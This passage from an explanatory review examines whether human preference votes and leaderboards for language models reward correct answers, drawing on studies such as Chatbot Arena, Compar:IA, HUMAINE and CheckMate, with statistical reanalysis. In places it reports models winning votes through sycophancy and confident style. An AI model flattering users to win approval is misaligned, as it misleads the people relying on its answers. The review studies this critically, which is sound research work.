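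With only 37 cases, the 95% interval around the users' 40.5% runs from about 26% to 57%, so users may have had no tendency to choose the less correct report. The AI judges decided which report was more correct and then voted themselves, so they would naturally choose reports that met their own standard more often than anyone else did. No statistician checked whether the judges were right, and users may have known things about their data that the judges did not.

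The 37 cases are also unusual. They are only 7% of the sample and exclude every comparison in which the more correct report also had the better figures. Across all 500 comparisons, each judge agreed with the user about two thirds of the time. The 40.5% is therefore evidence about what users do when one report has better charts and the other has sounder statistics, not about how often they choose the more correct analysis overall.

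### Conversations on any topic

Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, runs HUMAINE, a project that collects preferences about everyday conversations with language models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how it works. Participants in the United States and Britain choose a topic and send each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. They also pick an overall winner or declare a tie.

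Petrova and colleagues found that participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety, a category that includes reliability. So in at least 55% of comparisons, participants preferred one model overall but declared a tie in this category. Some may have discussed topics where reliability hardly mattered, while others may have been unable to judge it.

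Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026) covers 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from 23,707 people comparing 51 models. It describes a "reasoning paradox" in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave strong individual answers but finished in the lower half of the preference ranking. Prolific concludes that a model can be "more correct and less preferred". However, it considers the answers strong because a judge gave them high marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness. These marks don't establish that the answers were correct, because none of them is a check against known answers.

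Voters look better in comparisons of individual answers. Prolific had an AI judge score answers on "substance", meaning how well they achieved the user's goal. Voters chose a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering 2.49 times as often as they chose a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering.

This ratio seems to cover only about a quarter of the votes. Prolific reports that answers at first won on length or flattery in about 6.6% of contests, and that clear wins on substance were about 10 percentage points more common in mid-2025. These figures imply that about 17% of contests were clear wins on substance. The remaining votes include those for answers that were both more effective and more flattering. By 2026, the gap between the two kinds of win had narrowed to about 6 points. Prolific attributes this to the models becoming closer in quality, so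 that more of the contests were decided by style.

Prolific also estimated how each feature changes an answer's odds of winning. The table gives the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature, and the implied chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched answer. The pooled figures mix the effect of the answer with the general strength of the model that wrote it, while the within-model figures control for that strength.

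| Feature of the answer | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 (60%) | 1.28 (56%) |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 (57%) | 1.12 (53%) |
| Verbosity | 0.94 (48%) | 0.96 (49%) |

On both measures, substance matters more than flattery, but neither has a large effect on a single vote. Sycophancy was almost uncorrelated with substance (0.04), so flattering answers gained votes whether or not they were effective. Answers that expressed appropriate confidence were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). This fits the experiments described earlier, in which crowdworkers gave low scores to cautious answers.

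Participants in HUMAINE may not have judged each quality separately. A single factor, in effect an overall preference for one model, accounted for 65% of the variance in the five ratings. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every rating, but the same pattern could arise if some models really were better at everything. In about 17% of votes, participants did separate the qualities, rating the losing model higher on at least one. In conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, they were especially likely to choose one model while trusting the other more.

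Prolific also links the 65% to its attempts to predict votes from the conversations, which never got much beyond 66% accuracy, and suggests that the single factor sets a natural ceiling on prediction. The similarity between the figures is probably a coincidence, because the two percentages measure different things. A predictor that explained none of the variance would still be right about half the time by guessing.

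Prolific also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells access to human participants and benefits from evidence that ordinary people reward good answers. Outsiders cannot check the AI judge's scores because Prolific does not release the conversations. Its finding that voters also reward flattery is less convenient for its business, but that finding depends on AI scores too.

### How much an error costs

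*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) directly estimated how errors affect people's choices, using about 5,200 votes from the Chatbot Arena website, excluding ties. GPT-4 Turbo listed the minor, moderate and severe errors in each answer and rated other properties, such as friendliness and clarity. The study then estimated how often voters, and GPT-4 Turbo itself, would choose the answer with fewer errors of a given kind if the two answers were alike in every other measured way.

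| Advantage of the answer | Chance that people prefer it | Chance that GPT-4 Turbo prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

People seemed indifferent to minor errors and nearly indifferent to moderate ones, but tended to avoid severe ones. They disliked answers that stated the model's limits and favoured answers that supported an opinion they had expressed.

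The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo makes people look less sensitive to errors than they probably are, because the same model had also listed the errors. When four of the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with 85.1% of the errors listed. Any mistakes in the list would push the estimates for people towards 50%. Holding other properties constant may do the same, because if a severe error also makes an answer less relevant or less clear, part of the harm is counted under relevance or clarity. The 62.9% is therefore not the share of all votes won by the more correct answer.

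### Why the findings differ

The type of request explains some of the variation. Li and colleagues found that voters most favoured the absence of severe errors when a question called for knowledge, and rich information, length and good formatting when the request was for advice. A reader who wants holiday ideas can use a good suggestion from a list that also contains a mistake.

Many everyday conversations involve few or no factual claims. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found that most concerned recommendations, feelings, or political or moral questions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that we often can't tell from a vote in a general chat how the voter treats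 errors.

The size of the errors also matters. Most of the false statements in those conversations were plausible, such as slightly inaccurate numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors, and a user could easily miss them or not mind them. HelpSteer's annotators, by contrast, used much of a correctness scale that runs from completely wrong to completely right, and a wider range tends to produce a higher correlation.

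Raters also had different reasons for reading the answers. HelpSteer's annotators were paid to score correctness using written definitions. DSArena's users wanted to understand their own data and may have looked for the main findings without checking the methods. Some people reject a correct answer because they disagree with it. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda.

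The highest correlations with correctness, 0.85 and 0.94 in the HelpSteer datasets and 0.87 for the programmers, come from people who judged both correctness and helpfulness or usefulness themselves. A small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead used an AI judge to score the correctness of answers from assistants that can ask users clarifying questions. People who were given the relevant background information then compared 96 pairs of these answers. They called 39 pairs equally good and preferred the answer with the higher correctness score in 41 of the other 57 (72%).

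That is much higher than the 40.5% in DSArena, but these pairs did not have to involve a conflict between correctness and good presentation. As a rough comparison with the other studies, the bell-curve formula used earlier for the mathematicians' ratings converts a 72% chance of preferring the more correct answer into a correlation of about 0.64. This is close to the 0.62 that Dibia and colleagues found between usefulness and passing tests. With only 57 choices, though, the 95% interval runs from 59% to 82%, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.28 to 0.84. Leaving out ties probably also raised the 72%, because people are more likely to agree with a judge when they can see a clear difference.

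## Do the models people prefer also score higher on tests with known answers?

When a comparison includes models of very different strength, the models people prefer usually score higher on tests with known answers, even if individual votes often go to the wrong answer. The evidence for this is much weaker among the few leading models that users usually choose between.

### How averaging removes noise

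Suppose model A answers every question correctly, model B answers every question incorrectly, and voters pick A's answer only 55% of the time. After 25 votes, B still has about a 31% chance of being ahead. After 1,000 votes, that chance is less than one in a thousand, so the ranking is almost certainly right even though about 45% of the votes went to wrong answers.

Averaging votes removes only influences that favour model A on some votes and model B on others, such as a voter's mood. If B always writes longer answers and voters like long answers, B keeps that advantage however many people vote.

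*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) gives some idea of how noisy votes are before averaging. It ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users, using only that person's votes, and compared each ranking with the one from all users. With Bradley–Terry ratings, the average rank correlation was 0.04, and individual correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.75. The paper interprets this as showing that a typical user's preferences have almost nothing to do with the overall ranking. But each person cast far fewer votes than all users combined, so chance could explain much of the difference. The rating method also matters, since Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote, gave an average correlation of 0.43.

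### Four models in a quiz

When a study compares only a few models, a high correlation can depend on one of them. In the question-answering study by Lee and colleagues, 342 crowd workers took a multiple-choice quiz on subjects such as nutrition, chemistry and US foreign policy. Each worker had help from one of four models on half of the questions. Three of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the fourth was Jumbo, from AI21 Labs.

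| Model | Users' accuracy with the model | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 4.60 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 3.84 |
| Davinci | 48% | 3.52 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 3.26 |

The averages are 55.75% for accuracy and 3.805 for helpfulness. Putting the four pairs of scores into the formula for Pearson correlation gives 13.57 / 15.99, so r is about 0.85. For the rank correlation, let d be the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models. TextDavinci comes first on both measures, TextBabbage and Davinci each differ by one place, and Jumbo differs by two. This gives

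ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4

The two results differ because TextDavinci is far ahead on both measures, which raises r a lot but counts as only one matching rank in ρ. Among the other three models, r is −0.27. A ρ of 0.4 is weak evidence of agreement, since 9 of the 24 possible orders of four models would give a value at least that high.

The accuracy of the three weaker models differs by at most six points, and each figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so their order may be due to chance. The difference in helpfulness between TextBabbage and Jumbo is about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Fluency may have contributed to this difference. Users gave TextBabbage 3.84 for fluency and Jumbo 3.17, and although the helpfulness question asked them to ignore fluency, they may have found that hard.

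This table shows the accuracy of users and models working together, which can be quite different from a model's accuracy alone. On the nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four models on its own, but its users tied with TextDavinci's for the highest accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may have used the models to find relevant information instead of asking for the answer directly.

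### Human evaluations and benchmark scores

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with 160 benchmark scores for four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat model, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Paid annotators used a seven-point scale to compare each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison. The researchers then averaged the preferences within 55 overlapping categories and subcategories of request.

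Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of these averages. Among the best were HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and several subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Several other benchmarks had little or no correlation with people's preferences:

- OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science
- COPA, which tests cause and effect
- SIQA, which tests understanding of social situations
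- most of SciBench, a set of university science problems
- ETHOS, which tests the detection of hate speech

SciBench may have been too difficult for the Llama 2 models' scores to differ much. The OpenBookQA results are harder to explain this way.

Some types of request were also exceptions. Preferences on open questions and requests for language help, such as making a sentence friendlier, were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks. On safety requests and attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful replies, annotators preferred models with lower benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to provoke into such replies, or that safety tests may be poor.

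This study used thousands of human judgements, but each correlation is based on only four models. The models also belong to one family, in which larger versions tend to be better at many things, so two unrelated abilities could both improve with size and correlate almost perfectly. Some scores could also agree by chance. The 160 benchmarks and 55 preference scores make 8,800 pairs, and if every order were random and there were no ties, about 370 pairs would put the four models in the same order.

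Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three dimensions account for all the correlations, but data from only four models can't yield more than three. For each model, they fitted an equation to the other three and used it to predict the model's human ratings from its benchmark scores. The predictions were fairly accurate, though the researchers warn that the small sample limits how far this generalises.

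The type of test also matters in Estonian. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) compared benchmark scores with human judgements of answers to 47 translated questions. The correlation was 0.86 for exam questions, which have definite answers, and 0.80 for word definitions, but 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarising news. A summary can be good without using the same words as the reference, so the low correlation for summaries may mean that the automatic score is poor, not that people ignored quality.

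### Public leaderboards

*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores answers against known solutions, reported a correlation of 0.91 between its scores and Chatbot Arena's. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on the Arena than their test scores would suggest, possibly because people liked their style, according to the paper.

In a newer study, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found weaker agreement. They ranked 116 models using 127,092 votes, excluding ties, from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two unnamed models. They then calculated rank correlations between this ranking and seven measures of ability that don't use people's preferences.

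| Test | What it covers | Models compared | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.72 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.70 |
| LiveBench | Several subjects | 17 | 0.42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 10 | 0.54 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.41 |
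| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 10 | 0.38 |

The correlation for mathematics is fairly high, but it comes from only 13 models. The method used earlier for the mathematicians' ratings gives rough 95% intervals of 0.24 to 0.90 for mathematics and about −0.08 to 0.75 for LiveBench. The two comparisons used different websites, voters and models, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.42 doesn't show that voters became worse at recognising good models.

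Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The Compar:IA votes therefore correlate with GPQA Diamond about as well as one benchmark typically does with another. Their correlation with the votes on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, is only slightly higher, at 0.79. Each of these figures covers a different set of models.

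None of these benchmarks checks the answers that people voted on, but Chatbot Arena's operator, now called Arena, has begun to do so. On 14 July, it launched a leaderboard that includes the factual accuracy of models' replies (Arena, 2026). It labelled more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 pairs of replies in its text section. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (Arena, 2026) defines a factual claim as one that is true according to verifiable information from credible online sources.

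This leaderboard combines preference with accuracy, which has a default weight of 25%. It would therefore resemble the ordinary leaderboard even if voters ignored facts. Measuring how closely votes follow accuracy would require ranking the models by accuracy alone and comparing that ranking with the one based on votes.

### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind Chatbot Arena, describes an adjustment for the influence of style on votes, called style control. It adds the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

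P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the models, each d is a difference in one style feature, and each g is the weight of that feature. LMSYS used four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. A regression estimates all the strengths and weights together from the votes. Ranking the models by these strengths estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

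For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in any of the other three features would raise it to less than 51%.

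Adjusting the ranking for style moved Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, from 6th place to 18th, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. These changes show that the ranking depends on style, but they don't prove that Claude 3 Opus was more accurate.

Style control can't remove the effect of anything it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone. Arena later added a control for how positive an answer sounds, and warned that other unmeasured influences could remain. Style control can also remove too much. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which may be both longer and better. If people vote for the reasoning, the regression may attribute part of their preference to length, which would make the model's score too low.

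The Compar:IA data show no sign that style control brings votes closer to test results. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.74 for GPQA Diamond and from 0.42 to 0.28 for LiveBench. It also fell for the other five tests, although chance could explain each of the seven changes. When they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the correlation with the Epoch index fell to 0.64.

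Stronger models may organise their answers better. Models with higher ratings on Compar:IA used more formatting (r = 0.60), but those ratings come from the same votes, so they can't show whether the formatting accompanied better answers or just attracted voters.

### The leading models

Most published correlations cover a wide range of models. If votes and test scores correlate at 0.75 across all models, and the leading models' test scores are a third as spread out, the formula used earlier for CheckMate gives a correlation of about 0.35 among the leading models.

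A correlation that low would be hard to detect. With ten leading models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.36 to 0.80. Excluding zero would take about 32 models, more than most people would count as leading.

Two leaderboards that correlate closely overall can also differ widely near the top, which matters to someone choosing among the top few models. On Compar:IA, the ratings before and after the adjustment for formatting correlated at 0.985 across 116 models, yet Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd place to 24th.

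People also sometimes prefer a model with much lower test scores. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 5th and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 15th before style control, although Pro scored 155 on the Epoch index and Flash scored 140. With style control on, Flash ranked 12th and Pro 27th, so differences in length and formatting don't seem to explain the preference. Visitors may have asked questions that both models could answer, so Pro's extra ability would have made little difference to the votes.

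Models with almost the same rating can also have different strengths. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and used the results to estimate eight broad skills, including graduate-level reasoning and factual precision. Two of the models differed substantially in their skills even though their Chatbot Arena ratings were 1322 and 1316, which gives the higher-rated one a 51% chance of winning a vote against the other. Scores on *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models write answers of the requested length, also showed notable mismatches with Arena ratings, especially among the higher-rated models.

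Style still matters in votes between strong models. Zilinskas and colleagues separately analyzed 15,928 votes between models in Compar:IA's top tier and found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 13.5% higher odds of winning, equivalent to raising a 50% chance of winning to about 53%. If two leading models are almost equally accurate, an advantage of that size could decide which one ranks higher.

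Harder questions could make differences in accuracy more visible to voters. Arena has a category for expert-level requests, Arena Expert, which it recommends for telling leading models apart. Such requests probably produce more errors, but voters must know enough to notice them.

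## Does the correlation show that correctness makes an answer helpful?

Collins and colleagues caution that "correlation is not causation" and give this as a reason for adding expert case studies to their ratings. But they also conclude from the ratings that useful mathematical assistants need to be correct most of the time. That is a causal claim, because it implies that people would find a model's answers more helpful if a developer removed the errors.

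An error has a causal effect on a rating if the same person would have rated the same answer differently without it. Nobody can observe both ratings, because a person who has judged one version can't judge the other as if seeing it for the first time. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions under which ordinary preference data can substitute for the missing rating. One is that no unmeasured factor affects both which answers people see and how they rate them. Another is that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. If long answers were always correct and short ones always wrong, no amount of data could separate the effect of correctness from the effect of length.

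The causal claim has a simple diagram, in which the arrow means "influences":

correctness → helpfulness

Several other diagrams would also produce a high correlation between the two ratings.

### A single impression behind both scores

Raters may form one overall impression of an answer and let it colour both scores, which is the halo effect:

rated correctness ← overall impression → rated helpfulness

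Let T be an answer's true correctness, b the rater's overall impression, and e₁ and e₂ random errors, all independent of one another. Suppose that

rated correctness = T + b + e₁

rated helpfulness = b + e₂

Here true correctness has no effect on helpfulness. If T and b each have a variance of 1 and the errors each have a variance of 0.5, rated correctness has a variance of 2.5 and rated helpfulness a variance of 1.5. The two ratings share only b, so their covariance is 1, and

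r = 1 / √(2.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.52

CheckMate's design does little to prevent this. The same volunteer gave both scores on the same page, and the helpfulness question comes first in the published example of that page. Collins and colleagues asked for only two scores per answer to limit mental effort. That may have helped volunteers think about each question separately, but it isn't evidence that they did.

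A halo alone probably can't explain a correlation of 0.83. In this example, the variance of b would have to rise from 1 to about 4.8, and rated correctness would then correlate with true correctness at only 0.40. That seems too low for a group that included professors judging undergraduate mathematics. More plausibly, the correlation reflects both a halo and a real contribution of correctness to helpfulness. If rated helpfulness is T + b + e₂, the original variances give r = 2 / 2.5 = 0.80, with half of the covariance coming from true correctness and half from the halo.

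The impression may come from the answer's style. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, confident wording made crowdworkers notice fewer factual errors, and confident outputs got higher quality scores. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people perceived longer answers as more factual, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. These associations were weak, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.07, so length, lists and headings are unlikely to explain much of a correlation as high as 0.83.

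Influence could also run from one score to the other:

rated helpfulness → rated correctness

A volunteer who finishes a proof with the help of an answer has some reason to think the answer was right, and may then give it a high correctness score without checking every line.

### Differences between models

A strong model may write answers that are both more correct and more helpful, for unrelated reasons:

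rated correctness ← model → rated helpfulness

Suppose a weak model scores 1 or 3 on each scale and a strong model scores 4 or 6, with the two scores varying independently. Within each model, r is 0. But the weak model averages 2 and the strong one averages 5, so each lies 1.5 points from the overall average of 3.5. These differences add 1.5² = 2.25 to the covariance and to both variances, while the variation within each model adds 1 to both variances. When an analyst pools the two models' answers,

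r = 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 0.69

In CheckMate, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was positive within each of the three models, so differences between the models can't explain all of the pooled correlation. The published averages and standard deviations for each topic show that these differences explain very little of it, since on their own they would have produced a correlation of only about 0.07.

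Topics could matter too, since a model may be good at linear algebra and bad at number theory. If the scores had been unrelated within all 18 combinations of model and topic, the pooled correlation would have been about 0.25. It was 0.83, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.8 within a combination. The estimates of 0.25 and 0.8 are rough because the calculation weights every combination equally, but they rule out model and topic as the main explanation.

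Differences between models matter more in HUMAINE, Prolific's comparison of 51 models. Adjusting for model strength reduces the effect of sycophancy on the pooled votes by about 60%, and the effect of substance by about 38%, measured in log odds.

Prolific attributes the drop in sycophancy's effect after the adjustment to weak models that happen to flatter. But weak models lose more often, so their flattery would make the pooled effect smaller. The adjustment could reduce the effect only if the models that won more often were also more flattering on average. That is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that the models that rely most on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking.

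### Problems, raters and requests

A hard problem can lead a model into errors and also be difficult to explain well:

rated correctness ← problem difficulty → rated helpfulness

Each CheckMate volunteer worked on a different problem with each model, so difficulty varied between conversations. Sorting the answers by topic doesn't remove this variation, because each topic contained both well-known theorems and obscure exercises.

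Collins and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the models gave better answers to problems that appear often on the web. They compared the number of Google search results for each problem's name with the average ratings. No correlation was statistically significant or exceeded 0.2. But the number of search results is only a rough measure of how familiar a problem is, and an even rougher measure of how hard it is.

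Raters differ as well:

rated correctness ← rater → rated helpfulness

A generous rater gives higher scores for both correctness and helpfulness. Mathematical skill could lower both scores, because skilled mathematicians may notice more errors and need less help, or raise them, because they may ask clearer questions and get better answers. Volunteers with little AI experience were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often asked for a definition or a single step. Requests for definitions got some of the most helpful answers in the study, so experience with AI could have raised both scores by changing what volunteers asked.

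Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show why this is a problem whenever people write their own requests and then rate the answers. In their example, medical experts, who prefer detailed answers anyway, ask about niche topics and receive answers full of jargon. An analyst who pools their ratings with everyone else's could conclude that jargon makes answers more popular, and a model trained on that conclusion would write worse answers for patients. Assigning requests at random would remove the link between who people are and what they see. Otherwise, the analyst has to compare people of the same kind.

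CheckMate's data allow a partial solution, which is to compare only answers from the same conversation. This would hold the volunteer, the problem and the model fixed, but the requests would still differ. The conversations were also short, so each would provide few comparisons.

### When volunteers stopped asking

Volunteers decided when to end each conversation, so they influenced which answers exist. Collins and colleagues found that people tended to stop after an answer they scored above 4 on both scales or below 2 on both. One volunteer reported stopping when improvement seemed unlikely, sometimes after a very poor first answer. Another gave each model three queries in the first round to be fair to all of them.

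The diagram for stopping has its arrows the other way round:

correctness → stopping ← helpfulness

Looking only at the answers after which people stopped can create a correlation between two scores that are otherwise uncorrelated. Suppose the scores are independent, each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and people stop only when both are at least 5 or both are at most 2. The final answers then form two groups, one averaging 5.5 on each scale and the other 1.5, and r among them is 4 / 4.25, or about 0.94. The answers that scored high on one scale and low on the other are missing because nobody stopped after them.

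The published correlation avoids this problem because it includes earlier answers as well as final ones. If every answer were an independent draw, stopping would not change the overall mix of answers, just as couples who have children until they have a girl don't change the proportion of girls in the population.

Answers within a conversation aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem often keeps misunderstanding it. Conversations with mediocre answers may also last longer than those that clearly succeed or fail, and so contribute more answers to the data. These extra answers would probably lower the correlation, because their scores are near the middle of both scales.

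Volunteers also gave their scores only after the conversation had ended. Someone who had just solved the problem might remember every answer more favourably, and someone who had given up might remember them less favourably. Asking for a score straight after each answer would prevent this, but it would interrupt the conversation.

### How a correlation can hide a real effect

Low correlations can be as misleading as high ones. When raters are inconsistent, the correlation between their scores is lower than the correlation between the qualities they are trying to judge. If ρ is the correlation without random error, and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales, meaning how well independent ratings of the same answers would correlate, then

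r = ρ√(R₁R₂)

With ρ = 0.9 and both reliabilities at 0.6, the observed correlation would be only 0.54.

The formula can also be used to look for a halo. Since ρ can't exceed 1, r can't exceed √(R₁R₂) if the errors in the two ratings are independent. A correlation of 0.83 would therefore require reliabilities of about 0.83, which seems high for judgements of proofs. The trained students in the study by Welleck and colleagues had low agreement, though on a different measure, which suggests that two mathematicians would often disagree. If a second group rated the CheckMate answers and the reliabilities turned out to be 0.6, part of the published correlation would have to come from something about each volunteer that affected both scores, such as a halo or general leniency.

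A narrow range of correctness has a similar effect. Suppose helpfulness rises by β points for each point of correctness, plus some unrelated variation:

helpfulness = a + β × correctness + e

If σ is the standard deviation of correctness and σₑ that of the unrelated variation, the correlation is

r = βσ / √(β²σ² + σₑ²)

If σ shrinks while β and σₑ stay the same, r falls according to the formula used earlier for a change in spread. Shrinking σ to 0.3 of its former size lowers a correlation of 0.83 to about 0.41. If each answer is either right or wrong, σ shrinks this much when a model goes from being right half the time to about 98% of the time. The correlation falls by about half, but β hasn't changed, so each error lowers helpfulness by as much as it did before. r therefore depends on how often a model makes mistakes as well as on the size of the effect, β.

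### Adjusting for other features

Researchers who can't run an experiment often measure other features of the answers and adjust for them. The most thorough example is *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), which analysed 128,317 votes from Arena. An AI judge scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers also recorded 13 features of style, including length, tables and tentative wording.

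Arena's design removes several of the problems in CheckMate. Both answers in a contest respond to the same request from the same user, so neither the difficulty of the request nor the generosity of the rater can favour one side. Arena also chooses the two models at random. Fradkin and colleagues gave each model its own constant in their equation to avoid crediting accuracy for a model's general popularity. Differences between models' average scores made up only 9% of the variation in accuracy, so most of the variation was within models.

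When the two answers had different accuracy scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Serious errors mattered most in the estimates that hold model and style fixed. An average user would choose the more accurate answer 57% of the time when the scores were 10 and 7, and 73% of the time when they were 7 and 3. For comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 60% of the time. Accuracy mattered less for requests where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win.

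These results are better evidence for a causal effect than a simple correlation would be, but Arena randomises only the models, not which of their answers contain errors. When a model interprets a request correctly, its answer may be accurate, well organised and relevant, and the vote may reflect any of these qualities. Randomly assigning models doesn't separate their effects, because models differ in more than accuracy.

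The AI judge is another source of uncertainty. When a second judge scored a sample, the two judges ranked the two answers the same way, counting ties, in only 58% of contests. When both judges saw a difference, they agreed 84% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would make accuracy look less important than it is. Fradkin and colleagues also assumed that no user would prefer a less accurate answer, other things being equal. In the main version of their model, 16% of users put no weight on accuracy. A version that allowed negative weights fitted the votes equally well, and in that version 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate answers.

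Finally, voting on Arena is voluntary. Users who notice a glaring error may be more likely to vote than users who see two acceptable answers. If so, the votes would make errors seem to matter more to users in general than they do.

Results can also change with which features the regression includes. In the votes on data analyses collected by Sun and colleagues, the report with more pages won 50.4% of the time, which suggests that extra pages make no difference. After an adjustment for which models were competing, extra pages seemed to help, as a one-standard-deviation lead in pages multiplied the odds of winning by 1.31. With eight other features in the regression, including figures and tables, the multiplier fell to 0.73, so extra pages might hurt, but the 95% interval of 0.45 to 1.14 is also consistent with no effect.

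Each estimate measures something different. Longer reports tend to have more figures, so holding the number of figures fixed means comparing reports that use their extra pages for something else. Correctness raises the same difficulty, because an early mistake in a proof can make the rest of it confusing. An analysis that holds clarity fixed leaves out the harm the mistake did by making the proof less clear, while one that ignores clarity may attribute to the mistake the effects of careless writing that would have annoyed readers anyway. The votes alone can't show which analysis is right.

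Some important features may also be missing from the list. Prolific never predicted much more than 66% of HUMAINE's votes correctly, whatever features it measured. It also asked an AI model to explain voters' choices and turned the explanations into new features, such as whether an answer made a definite recommendation. When Prolific scored these features without knowing which answer had won, the new features made its predictions slightly worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model had been told which answer won.

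### Experiments that change the answer

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) distinguishes texts that cause good outcomes from texts that are only associated with them. Researchers can tell the two apart without listing every confounder by running an experiment. If they give randomly chosen texts to randomly chosen people, differences between the readers average out, and only the texts can explain the difference in outcomes.

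Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, did something close to this with factual errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, including a correct one and others with minor errors, major errors or poor grammar. They then edited the answers by hand so that each version had the intended flaws. A group of 377 crowdworkers compared every pair of versions, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries compared a sample of 200 pairs. The table shows the chance, calculated from the published Elo ratings, that each group would prefer the correct 100-word answer to another version.

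| Other version | Crowdworkers prefer the correct answer | Experts prefer the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| No errors, about 50 words | 67% | 68% |

Both crowdworkers and experts tended to prefer correct answers, and this preference generally grew with the number or severity of the errors. Crowdworkers cared more about length than about major errors, even though some of those errors were absurd. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, along with "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga. The experts' figures are less precise because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. Both groups often declared ties, which moves all the percentages towards 50%.

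The versions differed in more than their errors. In the stress example, the correct answer recommends regular exercise and a healthy diet, while the one with minor errors suggests tennis, yoga, a marathon and meditation with a named teacher. Readers may have liked the extra detail and disliked the errors, and the comparison measures only the combined effect.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more closely matched experiment, in which 308 participants saw answers to factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources, but kept the structure the same for correct and incorrect answers. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer and how actionable it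 was, from 1 to 7.

| Response | Justification, correct / incorrect | Actionability, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2.58 / 2.81 | 2.56 / 2.91 |
| Answer and explanation | 5.52 / 5.51 | 5.14 / 5.32 |
| Answer and sources | 4.45 / 3.90 | 4.90 / 4.59 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 5.99 / 5.44 | 6.13 / 5.62 |

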